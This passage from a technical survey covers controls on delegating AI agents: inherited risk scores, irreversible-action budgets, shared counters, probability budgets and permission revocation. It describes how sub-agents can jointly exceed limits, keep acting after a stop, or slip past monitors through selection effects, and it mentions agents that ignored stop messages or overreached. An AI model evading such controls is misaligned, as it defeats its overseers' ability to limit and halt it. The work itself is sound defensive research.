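Some parts of the record should not fade. The customers' addresses are still in B's brief even if B posts on the forum 20 turns after A read the logs. Muruaga's history keeps a record of the read until the session ends. Zeph treats a risky pair of tool calls as one more warning, worth 2 points if the calls are close enough together, so one pair is far too little to block anything.

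### What a returning sub-agent adds

The harness needs a rule for what happens to a sub-agent's record when the sub-agent finishes. Zeph's scoring code doesn't add a sub-agent's score to its parent's, so a parent could delegate a risky piece of work, receive the result and continue with an unchanged score. Kaptein and colleagues raise the general question of how a sub-agent's history should affect its parent's, but they don't settle it.

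If each sub-agent started with a copy of its parent's score, adding its final score to the parent's would count the copied part twice. For example, if sub-agent A starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.7, adding its final score to the parent's 0.6 gives 1.3, while adding only the increase gives the correct 0.7. Taking the higher of the two scores also works here, but it fails with several sub-agents. If A, B and C each go from 0.6 to 0.7, the highest score is 0.7, but the parent's new score should be 0.9, because together they added 0.3.

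Facts such as "an agent in this tree has read customer data" are easier to combine than scores, because recording them twice does no harm. The harness can merge the lists and keep the highest sensitivity level. The parent needs these facts even if it never opened the logs, since A's final message may quote the logs. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case at a bank, where one agent has information about a pending deal and delegates a question to an agent on the trading side. The answer can combine information that the bank must keep separate, even though neither agent broke a rule on its own.

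However, merging everything can be too strict. If A reads 40 log files and reports only that a disk is full, the merged record would still stop the parent from asking about full disks on the forum. Allowing the question would require a trusted check that A's message contains no customer data, much like the releases in Zheng and Yang's system.

### Whether an inherited score predicts harm

We found no published test of whether an inherited risk score predicts harm. Zeph's own tests confirm only the arithmetic, for example that when a parent's score is raised, its sub-agent starts with a score above zero but below the parent's. Zeph's settings refer to a "calibrated value" for the share of the score that sub-agents inherit, and the software warns users who set the share too far from it. The value is d^(ln 0.5 / ln d), where d is the fraction of a warning's weight that remains after each turn.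 This equals 0.5 for every d between 0 and 1, so the calibration isn't based on any data about agents.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) calculates risk scores for 17 simulated agents, from 35.2 for one that directs trades to 1.8 for one that retrieves internal data. These scores come from a formula too, so they can't show that agents with higher scores do more damage. Zheng and Yang tested whether particular facts are preserved from one control to the next, but not whether an accumulated score is useful.

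A proper test would run the same delegated tasks, with and without attacks, under each of the four ways to start a score, and count the harmful actions each method stopped and the legitimate tasks it interrupted. Until somebody does this, developers have better evidence for a shared history with a list of prohibited combinations than for any particular inherited score. They could still use a shared score to decide when to ask for human review, but a low score is not a good reason to skip the other checks.

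## Budgets for irreversible actions

Prohibited combinations and risk scores help detect problems, but they don't limit how often agents take permitted actions. In the repair case, sub-agent B is allowed to deploy, and its fifth deployment would look much like its first. The user therefore set a separate limit of 3 irreversible actions for the whole task, and the parent has used 1 of them.

A budget can limit the number of irreversible actions or the probability of serious harm. With a counting budget, such as "at most 3 irreversible actions", the harness only has to count. A probability budget, such as "at most a 1% chance that this task destroys customer data", requires someone to estimate the risk of each action. For both kinds, someone must first decide which actions count against the budget.

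### Which actions are irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation in time and at a reasonable cost. Most recoveries are partial. If an agent deletes a database table that has a nightly backup, an engineer can restore last night's version but not the orders customers placed this morning, and the service may be down until the restore finishes.

Muruaga scores irreversibility from 0 to 1, relative to how quickly the organisation needs to recover. The paper's example scores are 1.0 for an email to an outsider, 0.9 for a production database, 0.7 for a customer's personal record and 0.3 for a team document with a version history. These scores were not measured, and are meant for security teams to adapt.

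A backup makes a deletion reversible only while the backup exists and works. If an agent may delete both a table and its backup, either deletion alone is recoverable, but the two together are not. The harness should therefore count deleting a backup against the budget for irreversible actions, even though no data is lost at that moment.

Nobody can recall an email once it has left the company's server, though a correction may limit the damage. If the server held outgoing mail for ten minutes, sending would be reversible during that time. Engineers can often replace a faulty release within minutes, but they can't undo duplicate payments it has already taken, so the user in the repair case counts each production deployment as an irreversible action.

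Reading secret data is harder to classify because it changes nothing in the system. A harness can delete an agent's context, which comes close to undoing the read if the agent had no way to store or send what it read. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026), a preprint on probability budgets, leaves the classification to whoever defines the harm. If the policy treats reading the data as the harm, the read uses up budget.

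Sachin Malhotra recommends an "undo test" before giving an agent autonomy, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026). Operations that nobody can undo, or that could do unacceptable damage, should need a second key held by someone else. A budget doesn't replace that key, because it limits the number of irreversible actions agents take without any check on whether each one is a good idea.

### How sub-agents exceed a limit together

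Suppose the parent has 2 of its 3 irreversible actions left. It starts sub-agents A and B, gives both permission to deploy, and takes no more irreversible actions itself. The maximum number of irreversible actions A and B can take between them depends on how the harness sets their budgets.

| Method | A's limit | B's limit | Highest total for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets a fresh budget of 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
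| Each inherits the 1 already used, then counts alone | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The parent splits the remaining 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both use one shared counter | 2 between them | 2 between them | 3 |

Inheriting the used amount is an easy mistake to miss, because neither sub-agent exceeds the limit of 3 on its own record. If n sub-agents each inherit a used count of 1 and then count separately, the total can reach 1 + 2n. That is 11 for the five children OpenClaw allows each agent, and 7,811 for the 3,905 descendants its settings permit in principle.

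*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same fault in agents that rewrite their own code and start new versions of themselves. An agent allowed to spend 100 units produces two successors, and a check approves each of them for the same 100. Each check is correct on its own, but together the successors can spend 200. Zhu and Wang propose a rule that the successors divide whatever the original agent has not yet spent.

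### What an inherited count guarantees

Muruaga's gateway sets six ceilings when a session starts, including one on irreversible effects and one on cumulative "blast radius", a measure of how much damage agents could do. Each resource has a blast score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how irreversible the damage would be and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's example, a production database scores 0.88 and a shared team document scores 0.40.

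Muruaga proves a theorem about blast radius along a delegation chain. Number the agents in the chain, so that agent i receives its task from agent i − 1. For each agent, let R(i) be the resources its permissions cover, max(i) its ceiling and used(i) the amount already used. The resources it can still affect are

Reach(i) = {r in R(i) : blast(r) ≤ max(i) − used(i)}.

The theorem states that Reach(i) ⊆ Reach(i − 1), so a sub-agent can never affect anything that was out of its parent's reach. The proof has four steps:

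1. Attenuation narrows permissions at each hand-off, so R(i) ⊆ R(i − 1).
2. Ceilings may fall but never rise, so max(i) ≤ max(i − 1).
3. The sub-agent starts from its parent's used amount and can only add to it, so used(i) ≥ used(i − 1).
4. By steps 2 and 3, the sub-agent's remainder is no larger than its parent's. Any resource that fits the smaller remainder also fits the larger one, and by step 1 the parent's permissions cover it. The same argument applies at every later hand-off.

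If the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.3, it has 0.7 left, which is too little to reach the production database. A sub-agent that started with the same ceiling and nothing used could reach the database, so step 3 is needed. The same subtraction works for a count of actions. If the parent has a limit of 3 and has used 1, a sub-agent that inherits both numbers can take at most 2.

But the theorem compares one sub-agent with one parent and doesn't cover siblings' combined total. In the second row of the table, A and B each have 2 actions left, and the parent had 2. The theorem holds for both sub-agents, yet the total can reach 5. By default, Muruaga lowers the blast-radius ceiling to 70% of the parent's at each hand-off, but two siblings with separate ceilings would still have 140% of their parent's ceiling between them.

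A count copied at the hand-off can also go out of date within a single chain. If the parent starts B and then uses its own last 2 actions, the parent's used amount is 3 while B's copy is still 1. Step 3 then fails, and B can take 2 more actions than the task allows. The theorem holds while agents are working only if the parent's later actions also raise B's used amount.

Muruaga's paper doesn't specify whether an action by one agent also raises its sibling's used amount. The gateway updates the used amount before each action, in one step that no other action can interrupt, and it holds the authorisation state for the whole session. Both features would suit a single shared counter, but the definitions give each agent its own used amount. In the paper's budget test, the gateway blocks a third transfer when the maximum is 2, and the delegation tests follow chains rather than siblings. A developer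 who adopts the design should test it with two siblings that both try to use the last remaining action.

### Splitting a budget or sharing a counter

Most work on shared budgets concerns money and computing. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. It proposes that every agent work under a contract that limits its tokens, tool calls, time and cost. When agents delegate, a conservation law requires that the combined use of each resource by all the agents stay within the total budget.

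To follow this law, the parent divides its budget before the sub-agents start. It holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and divides the rest either equally, by expected difficulty, or on request. A sub-agent that delegates further must take its own sub-agents' budgets from its share. When a sub-agent finishes, any unused budget returns to a common pool. If every agent follows the rule, the whole tree stays within the original budget at any depth.

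Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research topics with three agents in sequence, and the shares never added up to more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. The software can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the one that breaks the limit. The "zero violations" result therefore applies to the shares the parent handed out, not to the tokens each agent used.

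Irreversible actions are easier to budget in this respect because a deployment always uses exactly one. The harness can deduct that action before the deployment runs, and refuse the deployment if none are left. Stopping an agent after it exceeds its limit would be too late, since the deployment can't be undone.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a library that keeps programmers from mistakenly reusing a budget. The library uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. A program can't copy a budget. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and returns a smaller one, and splitting it returns two parts that add up to the original. If a programmer gives the same budget to two sub-agents, or uses the original after a split, the program doesn't compile.

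Khan's main experiment ran three sub-agents at once with a joint budget of 60 units, and each made a model call that used 23. In the version without this protection, each sub-agent checked the shared counter before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. All three checked before any of them had recorded its usage, so all three went ahead and used 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials. The trials were almost identical repeats, so they show that the fault is real but not how often it occurs in practice.

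The repair could have the same fault. If 1 irreversible action is left and B and C both check the counter before either deploys, both will see 1 left and deploy, bringing the total to 4.

Two corrections kept spending within the limit in all 30 trials. One was a lock on the shared counter, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the counter and reserve units. The other was an equal split of the budget among the three sub-agents. To be safe, the software reserved an estimated 31 units per call. One sub-agent could run with the lock, but none could with the split because each received only 20 units. When Khan raised the budget to 100, each share was 33 and all three ran.

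A correctly locked counter is therefore as safe as Khan's library, which mainly helps when a programmer forgets the lock. Of 110 bug reports, feature requests and similar entries from open-source agent projects, Khan attributes 11 to parallel delegation of this kind. That number is rough, since a second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the categories. The library also works only within one running program, and most of those projects use Python.

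Small budgets make an equal split even less practical. In the repair case, 2 actions are left for three sub-agents, so at least one sub-agent gets none, and the parent has to guess which one won't need any. A shared counter avoids the guess, but A could use both actions before B has a patch ready. The harness could combine the two methods by reserving one action for B's deployment and leaving the other in a shared counter, which would keep the total at 3.

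### Restarts and unknown outcomes

A counter in the harness's working memory disappears when the program stops. If it resets each time, an agent that restarts after every piece of work gets 3 new actions per round, or 30 in ten rounds. The model's context and progress files that the agent can edit aren't safe places for the count. It has to be in durable storage that agents can't write to, under an identifier that stays the same for the whole task. Muruaga's budget, like the history of past actions, covers only one session.

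*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an experimental draft from one author and not an agreed standard, proposes a protocol for such budgets. A signed grant states what an agent may do and how much budget it has, and a shared database records how much the agents have used. The signature alone can't enforce the limit, because an agent could present the same grant to two servers that don't share their records. The draft therefore requires every program that accepts the grant to use the same database. If developers can't arrange that, the draft requires them to describe the limit as applying to each program separately.

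In the draft, a parent that delegates transfers part of its budget to the sub-agent instead of copying it. The database deducts the sub-agent's share from the parent's balance before it registers the sub-agent's grant. Khan's split uses the same principle, but the draft's method also works across several machines and survives a restart.

If the connection drops just after B sends the command to deploy, B doesn't know whether the deployment went ahead. If the database then returns the action to the budget and B tries again, the service may receive two deployments while the record shows one. Schrock uses the term "effect boundary" for the point after which an outside effect may have happened. Past that point, a missing reply doesn't justify restoring the budget, so an operation with an unknown outcome still counts against it. Each operation also has its own identifier, and the database won't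 run the same operation twice.

This rule can waste budget, since two dropped connections could use up the remaining 2 actions without a single deployment. The harness can reduce the waste by checking the production server before it records the outcome, and not counting the action if there is proof that nothing happened. Without that proof, the user can still grant another action, which is safer than letting the agent assume that the command failed.

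### Limiting the probability of harm

Counting actions gives a one-line fix the same weight as a rebuild of the whole database. In Wang's method, Progressive Risk Vesting, each action uses up part of a budget according to its risk. The user sets the total budget, δ (delta), as the highest acceptable probability that the task causes a defined harm, such as the loss of customer data.

Sub-agents start in a sandbox where outside controls make that harm impossible, for example a copy of the code with no network access. They can draft patches, run tests and start more sub-agents there without using any of the risk budget, though they still use computing time. When a sub-agent requests an action or permission that could cause the harm, a program called the governor handles the request in four steps:

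1. It applies fixed rules, such as the ban on altering the customer table, and refuses anything they forbid.
2. It sets a charge, which must be an upper limit on the probability that this request causes the harm.
3. It compares the charge with the remaining budget. If the charge is too high, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
4. It deducts the charge and authorises one execution, as a single operation.

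Suppose δ is 1% and the governor deducts 0.4% for B's deployment, which leaves 0.6%. If B then requests a change to the database structure at 0.7%, the governor refuses, but a smaller change at 0.3% would fit. The governor deducts again for a retry if the first attempt may have had an effect. A request that a person has approved still goes through the governor, which deducts for it as usual.

The method comes with a bound on the total risk. Number the authorised actions in order, let H₁, H₂ and so on be the events that each one causes the harm, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be their charges. The bound has two conditions. Given everything the governor knew before action i, the probability of Hᵢ must be at most aᵢ. The charges must also add up to at most δ in every possible run. Then

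P(at least one authorised action causes the harm) ≤ δ.

The proof is short:

1. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the first n actions, it is therefore at most P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ).
2. Each P(Hᵢ) is an average over all the histories that could come before action i. The probability of harm is at most aᵢ for every such history, so P(Hᵢ) is at most the average value of aᵢ.
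3. The sum in step 1 is therefore at most the average of a₁ + … + aₙ. Those charges never exceed δ in total, so neither does their average.
4. The limit holds for every n, so it also holds for the whole task, however many actions it includes.

Step 1 doesn't require the actions to be independent. If two sub-agents share a model and its weakness, the bound still holds as long as each charge takes that weakness into account. The parent doesn't have to plan the delegation tree beforehand, because the governor sets each charge just before the action. An agent may also pass parts of its budget to its sub-agents, provided that its own charges and the parts it passes on add up to no more than it held.

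### Charging at the action

A simpler rule would reserve part of the risk budget for every sub-agent when it starts. Wang argues that this discourages useful exploration. If the budget is 1% and each sub-agent reserves 0.2%, the parent can start only five. If the governor instead deducts from the budget only for irreversible actions, the parent can ask twenty sub-agents for a patch, compare the results in the sandbox and deploy the best one, with a single deduction of 0.2%.

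The sub-agents that act are a subset of those that start. If both rules deduct the same amount per sub-agent, the total for those that act can't exceed the total for all that start. Any plan that fits the parent's budget when every sub-agent that starts is counted therefore also fits when only those that act are counted, with the same actions and the same probability of harm.

Wang illustrates the benefit with 200,000 simulated episodes. In each, a parent generates candidate solutions, sees a noisy score for each and activates the one with the highest score. The risk budget is 0.05 and each charge is 0.01, so the parent can generate at most five candidates if each one is charged to the budget. If only the activated candidate is charged, the best number to generate is 14. The average value of the result, minus a small penalty per candidate, then rises from 0.697 to 0.737, or about 6%.

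The simulation used no language model, and Wang states that neither it nor the paper's other numerical study estimates safety in deployed agents. The comparison also favours Wang's method, because the alternative rule never returns the reservation of a discarded candidate. If the parent got unused shares back, as in Ye and Tan's system, it could reuse the reservations of four discarded candidates for new ones, so the method's advantage would probably be smaller.

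Exempting exploration from the budget also depends on a sandbox that prevents the harm. If the user's definition of harm includes leaking the email addresses that A reads in the production logs, and A can send messages externally, A isn't in a sandbox in Wang's sense, and the governor has to count its access against the budget. Drafting a patch in an isolated copy of the code would still be exempt.

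Charging late can also waste work. A sub-agent may spend an hour on a patch and then find that the others have used up the budget. The parent can reserve part of the budget for an action it knows it will need, as with B's deployment, and leave the rest for whichever sub-agent turns out to need it.

### When selection changes the risk

The bound requires each charge to be valid for the action the parent selected. A monitor that is right on average may not meet this condition. In Wang's example, half of the candidate branches (sub-agents with their proposed actions) can't cause harm, and the other half cause it with probability 2r. The monitor reports r for every branch, which is correct on average over all the branches.

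Suppose the parent can distinguish the two groups and activates only branches from the risky one. The governor deducts r from the budget each time, but the true risk is 2r. If r is 0.5%, two actions would use up a 1% budget, but their true risks would add up to 2%.

A parent could do this without bad intent. In the repair case, the harmless branches might only change a log message, while the risky ones change how the service writes to the database. If the fault is in the database code, the parent has a good reason to choose a risky branch. It would choose that branch because it changes database writes, and the same fact shows that the branch is more dangerous than average.

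Several levels of delegation can make the error larger. Suppose one branch in eight carries all the risk, with probability 8r, so the average is still r. If three agents in a chain each narrow the choice to the half that contains the risky branches, only risky branches remain. The monitor would still report r, an eighth of the true risk.

To avoid this, the governor has to base its charge on everything that influenced the choice, including the parent's test results and reasons for choosing the branch. The monitor's developers have to test it on the branches that parents send forward, not only on randomly selected ones, and test it again if parents start to choose differently.

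### When authorised agents authorise others

Wang also models what happens without a budget, when agents with the power to do harm can pass that power on. Each authorised agent causes harm with the same small probability p and authorises a random number of other agents, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. All agents behave independently, and the tree of authorised agents can grow forever.

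Let h be the probability that an agent and all its authorised descendants cause no harm. The agent itself must cause no harm, which has probability 1 − p, and the same must be true of the part of the tree under each agent it authorises. For a Poisson number of children, this gives

h = (1 − p) × e^(R(h − 1)),

and the probability of harm somewhere in the tree is 1 − h, using the largest solution for h between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of solving this equation for two values of p.

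| Average number of agents each one authorises (R) | Total risk if p = 0.001 | Total risk if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.45% |
| 1.5 | 58.4% | 58.3% |

At R = 0.5, authorisations soon die out. The tree contains 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 authorised agents on average, so the total risk is about twice the risk of one agent, and making each agent a hundred times safer reduces the total risk a hundredfold.

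At R = 1, the total risk is roughly √(2p). For p = 0.001, this gives 4.5%, close to the exact 4.4%. Making each agent a hundred times safer now reduces the total risk only about tenfold.

At R = 1.5, making agents safer barely helps, because the tree has a 58% chance of never dying out, and a tree that grows forever has endless chances to cause harm and eventually does. Wang's published figures, which use p = 0.005, follow the same pattern. The total risk is 1.2% at R = 0.6, 9.7% at R = 1 and 51.9% at R = 1.4.

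Only agents that receive the power to do harm count towards R. If an agent with that power starts three sandboxed sub-agents on average and each has a 20% chance of receiving it, R is 0.6. OpenClaw allows five children per agent, and at that limit R would stay below 1 only if fewer than one in five received the power. If a harness gives every sub-agent its parent's permissions, R equals the average number of sub-agents per agent, which can easily exceed 1.

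The model is highly simplified, and the 58% is not a forecast for any real system. Real trees stop growing when the task ends or the money runs out, and a depth limit prevents endless growth. The model also does not cap the risk budget. With a cap and valid charges, the governor would refuse further authorisations once the agents had used up δ, whatever the value of R.

Assuming independence is another simplification, and it can understate the risk. If all the agents share a defect that exists with probability 1% and always leads to harm, the total risk is at least 1%. At R = 0.5 and p = 0.001, such a defect would raise the total from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

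### Budgets without reliable probabilities

The main objection to a probability budget is that nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of it each action should use. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than 0.1% of the time, a team would need about 3,000 comparable, independent trials with no failures. Few teams have records of that many comparable production repairs. Even Anthropic's test of auto mode included only 52 real cases of overreach.

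The charge has to be valid for the next action's particular history, so even a large set of trials might not be comparable to that action. An injected instruction in a log can turn a routine deployment into an attack, and trials that included no such log are then of little use. Wang accepts that the theorem assumes valid charges and doesn't show how to obtain them. Wang suggests calibrating the governor separately for different groups of actions, or using statistical limits that remain valid as data accumulate, but warns that a change in conditions or a deliberate attack could defeat either method.

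One reply is that the charges only have to be upper limits, so a team that can show only that deployments fail less than 1% of the time can charge 1% for each. Moderate errors are also tolerable, since the total risk is still at most 2δ if every charge is half of what it should be. Neither point helps if an attacker makes an action almost certain to cause harm and the governor still charges 0.1%. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat δ as the actual risk of a task that involves untrusted text, but it isn't a reason to reject the accounting method.

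A limit on the number of irreversible actions needs no risk estimates and still bounds the total risk. If the limit is 3 and each action has a probability of harm of at most q, given everything that came before it, then the total probability of harm is at most 3q, however many sub-agents the parent starts. This is Wang's theorem with the same charge for every action, and it holds even if the user doesn't know q. In the branching model with R = 1.5 and p = 0.001, a limit of 3 authorised agents would keep the total risk at or below 0.3%, compared with 58% without a limit.

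Even an attacker who takes full control of B can make it take only the 2 remaining irreversible actions, provided that every such action passes through the counter. The limit doesn't depend on accurate estimates. But a single action can still be a disaster, so the limit is useful only alongside narrow permissions and the ban on altering the customer table.

Counting actions also creates a loophole, because an agent can put more into each one. It might combine ten risky changes in one deployment or send one email to 5,000 customers. The user should therefore count effects, such as recipients or deleted records, instead of commands. It would also help to set a separate limit for each kind of action, such as 2 deployments, 1 message to the vendor and no deletions. Malhotra similarly recommends that an agent's budget account for quantity, speed, reversibility and whether anyone is watching.

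Rough risk estimates can be useful alongside a count. The harness could require each action to fit within both the count and a risk budget, or ask the user to approve any action with a high estimated risk. A wrong estimate could then block useful work or miss a danger, but it couldn't let the agents take more actions than the count allows.

It is not yet known whether the estimates add enough to justify the effort. Wang proposes to test Progressive Risk Vesting in disposable coding environments and on AgentDojo's banking tasks, measuring catastrophic actions and completed tasks. The test would compare it with unrestricted delegation and with deducting from the budget for every sub-agent that starts, using equal computing resources. It should also include a plain shared counter, since that is the simplest alternative and the one a developer could build today.

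## Revoking permission and stopping sub-agents

A budget stops agents once they have used it up, but the user may want to stop them sooner. Suppose the user sees the repair going wrong and ends the parent agent. Its sub-agents are separate runs, possibly on other machines, and the work can continue in several ways:

- B and C may keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a terminated supervisor whose sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned", and recommends that an interruption of the parent reach them too.
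- They may hold copies of credentials that still work. In an example from Tran-Truong and colleagues, a worker keeps a live token for a tool after the user cancels the task.
- They may be following a brief that the parent wrote before the user changed the plan.
- They may have queued actions, such as a deployment scheduled for midnight, which will run even if no agent is left.

The same problems arise if a reset clears the parent's context, because the parent may then have no record of its sub-agents. They also arise if the user withdraws a single permission and leaves everything else running.

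### What a stop command guarantees

A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model reads and obeys it, and Yue's inbox agent did not. A framework's cancel command is stronger because ordinary code carries it out, but it often fails to stop an action in progress.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether a tool's effect still happens after a framework reports that the run has been cancelled. The tests covered six open-source frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each test used a small program, without a language model, that started a tool and cancelled the run while the tool was working.

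In all six cases, the tool completed its action despite the stop. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread. Khan repeated the test in three of them with tools that Python can interrupt, and those stopped cleanly. In the JavaScript version, even an interruptible tool completed its action. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on how someone wrote the tool, which the person pressing the button can't see.

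Time limits were no more reliable. In three frameworks, the tool still took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow its built-in time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer at least finds out about the problem before the agent runs.

Each of these failures lets through one action that was already in progress. In a delegation tree, every agent may have an action in progress, and some may have queued more.

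### The steps of revocation

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how to withdraw a permission and confirm that nothing can still use it. The original permission, which the paper calls an authorisation root, has a version number called an epoch, and every permission derived from it records the version it depends on. The aim is "root-scoped quiescence", meaning that the withdrawn version can't cause any new protected action and the system has accounted for every action it had already let through.

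The protocol has four main parts:

1. Withdraw the root. A central ledger retires the current version in a single step that no other change can interrupt. From then on, no agent can obtain, pass on or widen a permission under that version. The same step fixes the list of services to check and of messages between them that still carry the old permission.
2. Refuse new actions. Each service that can carry out a protected action, such as the production server, learns of the withdrawal and sets up a barrier. After that, it rejects every action that relies on the old version.
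3. Deal with work in progress. Everything that carries the old permission has to end, including running tasks, credentials, timers and queued messages. An action that a service accepted before its barrier may finish, but the service must issue a receipt for it. Work may also continue if another valid permission covers it.
4. Confirm the result. Each service signs a report on its own outstanding work, and a separate verifier combines the reports.

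The first step alone doesn't stop an agent that already has permission. Until the production server has its barrier, that agent can still deploy.

Two services' reports can both be true and still miss a message in transit. Suppose a build server sends a deployment job and then reports that it has nothing left to send, while the production server reports an empty queue just before the job arrives. To detect such messages, each message has its own identifier, and the verifier checks that the messages sent are exactly those that a service has accepted or refused or that have expired.

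The verifier returns "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. If it finds work still open, it returns "not quiescent", and if evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". Neither waiting longer nor an agent's claim to have stopped can turn either of the last two results into a success.

### What the confirmation guarantees

Let c be the withdrawal and b(p) the barrier at service p. If the verifier certifies quiescence, the following holds for every service on the list:

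- c came before b(p).
- If an action under the old version was unfinished at c, or if p accepted it later, p accepted it before b(p) and has issued a receipt for it.
- p accepts no action under the old version after b(p), however long the system keeps running.

The proof rules out three ways a certificate could be wrong. First, a service cannot accept an action after its barrier, because the barrier by definition rejects such actions. Second, a service's report must list every action it accepted before the barrier, and the verifier does not issue a certificate if any of those actions lacks a receipt. Third, if an action were hidden in a message between services, the messages sent would not match those accounted for.

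The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of services, barriers that no action can bypass, and honest reports. Some outside services can neither list their outstanding work nor refuse old permissions. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier could reach a firmer verdict than "indeterminate" for these services, because one with a late action waiting can look exactly like one without.

Tests of the protocol covered 17 cases in which a separate worker process had already scheduled an action. In the two cases where the test program only sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still went through. The action also went through when the program withdrew the root without setting up a barrier. When the program did both, the barrier rejected the action, even after a restart and when the action came from a process that had started before the withdrawal.

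All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker confirmed these results and rejected 44 falsified records. The actions were harmless test entries, and the tests used no language model or outside service. The tests show that the barrier itself stops a late action, but not how easily a company could get its real suppliers to install one.

### Withdrawing deployment while C is deploying

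Suppose B has passed its deployment permission to C, and the user withdraws that permission just as C starts a deployment. The result depends on when C's command reaches the production server.

| C's command reaches the server | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal, and is still running | The deployment may finish, and the server issues a receipt |
| After the withdrawal but before the barrier | The same |
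| After the barrier | The server refuses it |
| At an unknown time, because the connection dropped | Indeterminate until someone checks the server |

In the first two rows, the deployment uses one of the two remaining irreversible actions. The withdrawal doesn't stop it, though the user may have expected it to, because in this protocol an action can't be stopped once the server can complete it without another permission check. Developers can move that point. For example, if a release goes to ten servers in groups, the software can check the permission again before each group, so a withdrawal stops the remaining groups.

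The harness must also look for deployments that B or C has scheduled. If B set up an automatic retry, it must end too, or the barrier must block it.

Withdrawing permission doesn't undo a deployment. To restore the previous release, an agent would have to deploy again, which the user has just forbidden. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation. The user could issue a new grant that allows one agent to restore the previous release and nothing else.

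Meanwhile, A should be able to keep reading logs. This is easiest if the user's permission to deploy was a separate root from the start. If one root covers the whole repair, withdrawing it also stops A, unless the user issues a narrower grant that A's work can move to.

### Sub-agents with more than one parent

When each agent has only one parent, withdrawing a permission from an agent also withdraws it from every agent below. But in some systems, several parents share a specialist agent, and it is less clear which agents should lose the permission. Suppose A and B both allow a test runner, T, to use the staging server, and A withdraws its permission. A rule that cancels everything below A's grant would stop T, although B still needs T.

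Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for this case. Draw every agent as a point and every delegation as an arrow from parent to sub-agent. Let reach(G) be all the agents that a chain of arrows connects to the root. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose permission are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

that is, those that were connected before and are not connected afterwards. T keeps its permission because the arrow from B remains.

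Withdrawals can't always be processed separately. If T has permission from both A and B, and both withdraw it, T should stop. But a program that calculates each withdrawal from the original graph will keep T running each time, because the other permission is still in place. Combining the two results then stops no agents. The software has to remove both arrows before it checks which agents are still connected. Liu and colleagues find the same fault in an example that uses role-based access control, where permissions belong to roles instead of people. A service account held two roles, and removing both at once should have cut off three agents, but the separate calculations cut off none.

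A command can also cover too few agents. If C has delegated work to an agent at another company, a command that covers only the first company's agents will not reach that agent.

The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph to see how common shared agents are. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several parents. The researchers chose the workflows themselves, so this result doesn't estimate how common shared agents are in real products. The rule assumes that one parent's permission is enough, so a policy that requires both A and B to agree would need a different rule.

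Earlier role-based access control models covered multi-step delegation and the delegation of individual workflow tasks. According to Zhu and Wang, those models determine who keeps a permission after a change but don't cover actions that agents had already started under the old permission. T's current test run may therefore still depend on A's grant. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, T can continue the run only after the software has explicitly moved it to B's grant, with no wider scope than before.

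### What record of delegation to keep

A list of current permissions isn't enough to handle a withdrawal, because it doesn't show who granted each one. Suppose the parent and sub-agent B may both deploy. B may have received this permission only from the parent, or also directly from the user. The list is the same in both cases, but if the user withdraws the parent's permission, B should lose its own in the first case and keep it in the second.

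Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, ask how much a system has to remember to get every such case right. They define the residual state of a history h as

ρ(h) = {z : h followed by z is valid},

where z is any future sequence of grants, withdrawals and uses. A system may treat two histories alike only if their residual states are the same.

Their main theorem states that, with N agents below the root, there are at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different residual states in which exactly the same agents can reach each other through delegation. The proof constructs them:

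1. Arrange the agents in a chain in which each gives the permission to the next, for example user → parent → B → C.
2. Add any selection of shortcuts that skip at least one step. Here N = 3, and the possible shortcuts are user → B, user → C and parent → C. In general there are N(N−1)/2.
3. No shortcut changes who can reach whom, because the chain already connects everyone in that order.
4. Each shortcut can still matter later. To find out whether parent → C exists, withdraw every other grant to C. C can still act only if the shortcut is there.
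5. Every selection of shortcuts therefore needs its own state, which gives 2³ = 8 states in this example.

The record of who granted what is small, so saving storage is not a good reason to discard it. For 20 agents, the theorem requires at least 190 bits, or about 24 bytes, for a single permission. For N agents, the memory needed grows in proportion to N if permissions cannot be withdrawn, and to N² in the worst case if they can. Allowing each agent only one parent reduces this to about N log N, but then no agent can have a backup source of permission. The greater danger is a summary that keeps "C may deploy" but omits where the permission came from.

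The paper also distinguishes two kinds of withdrawal. Under one rule, a withdrawal removes only the named grant, and the grants further down stay on record but have no effect. If the user withdraws B's permission to deploy and restores it the next day, C automatically gets its permission back. Under the cascading rule, C's grant is removed too, and B has to issue a new one. The cascading rule seems safer for agents, because C may still be working from the brief it had before the withdrawal.

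### Whether models can keep track

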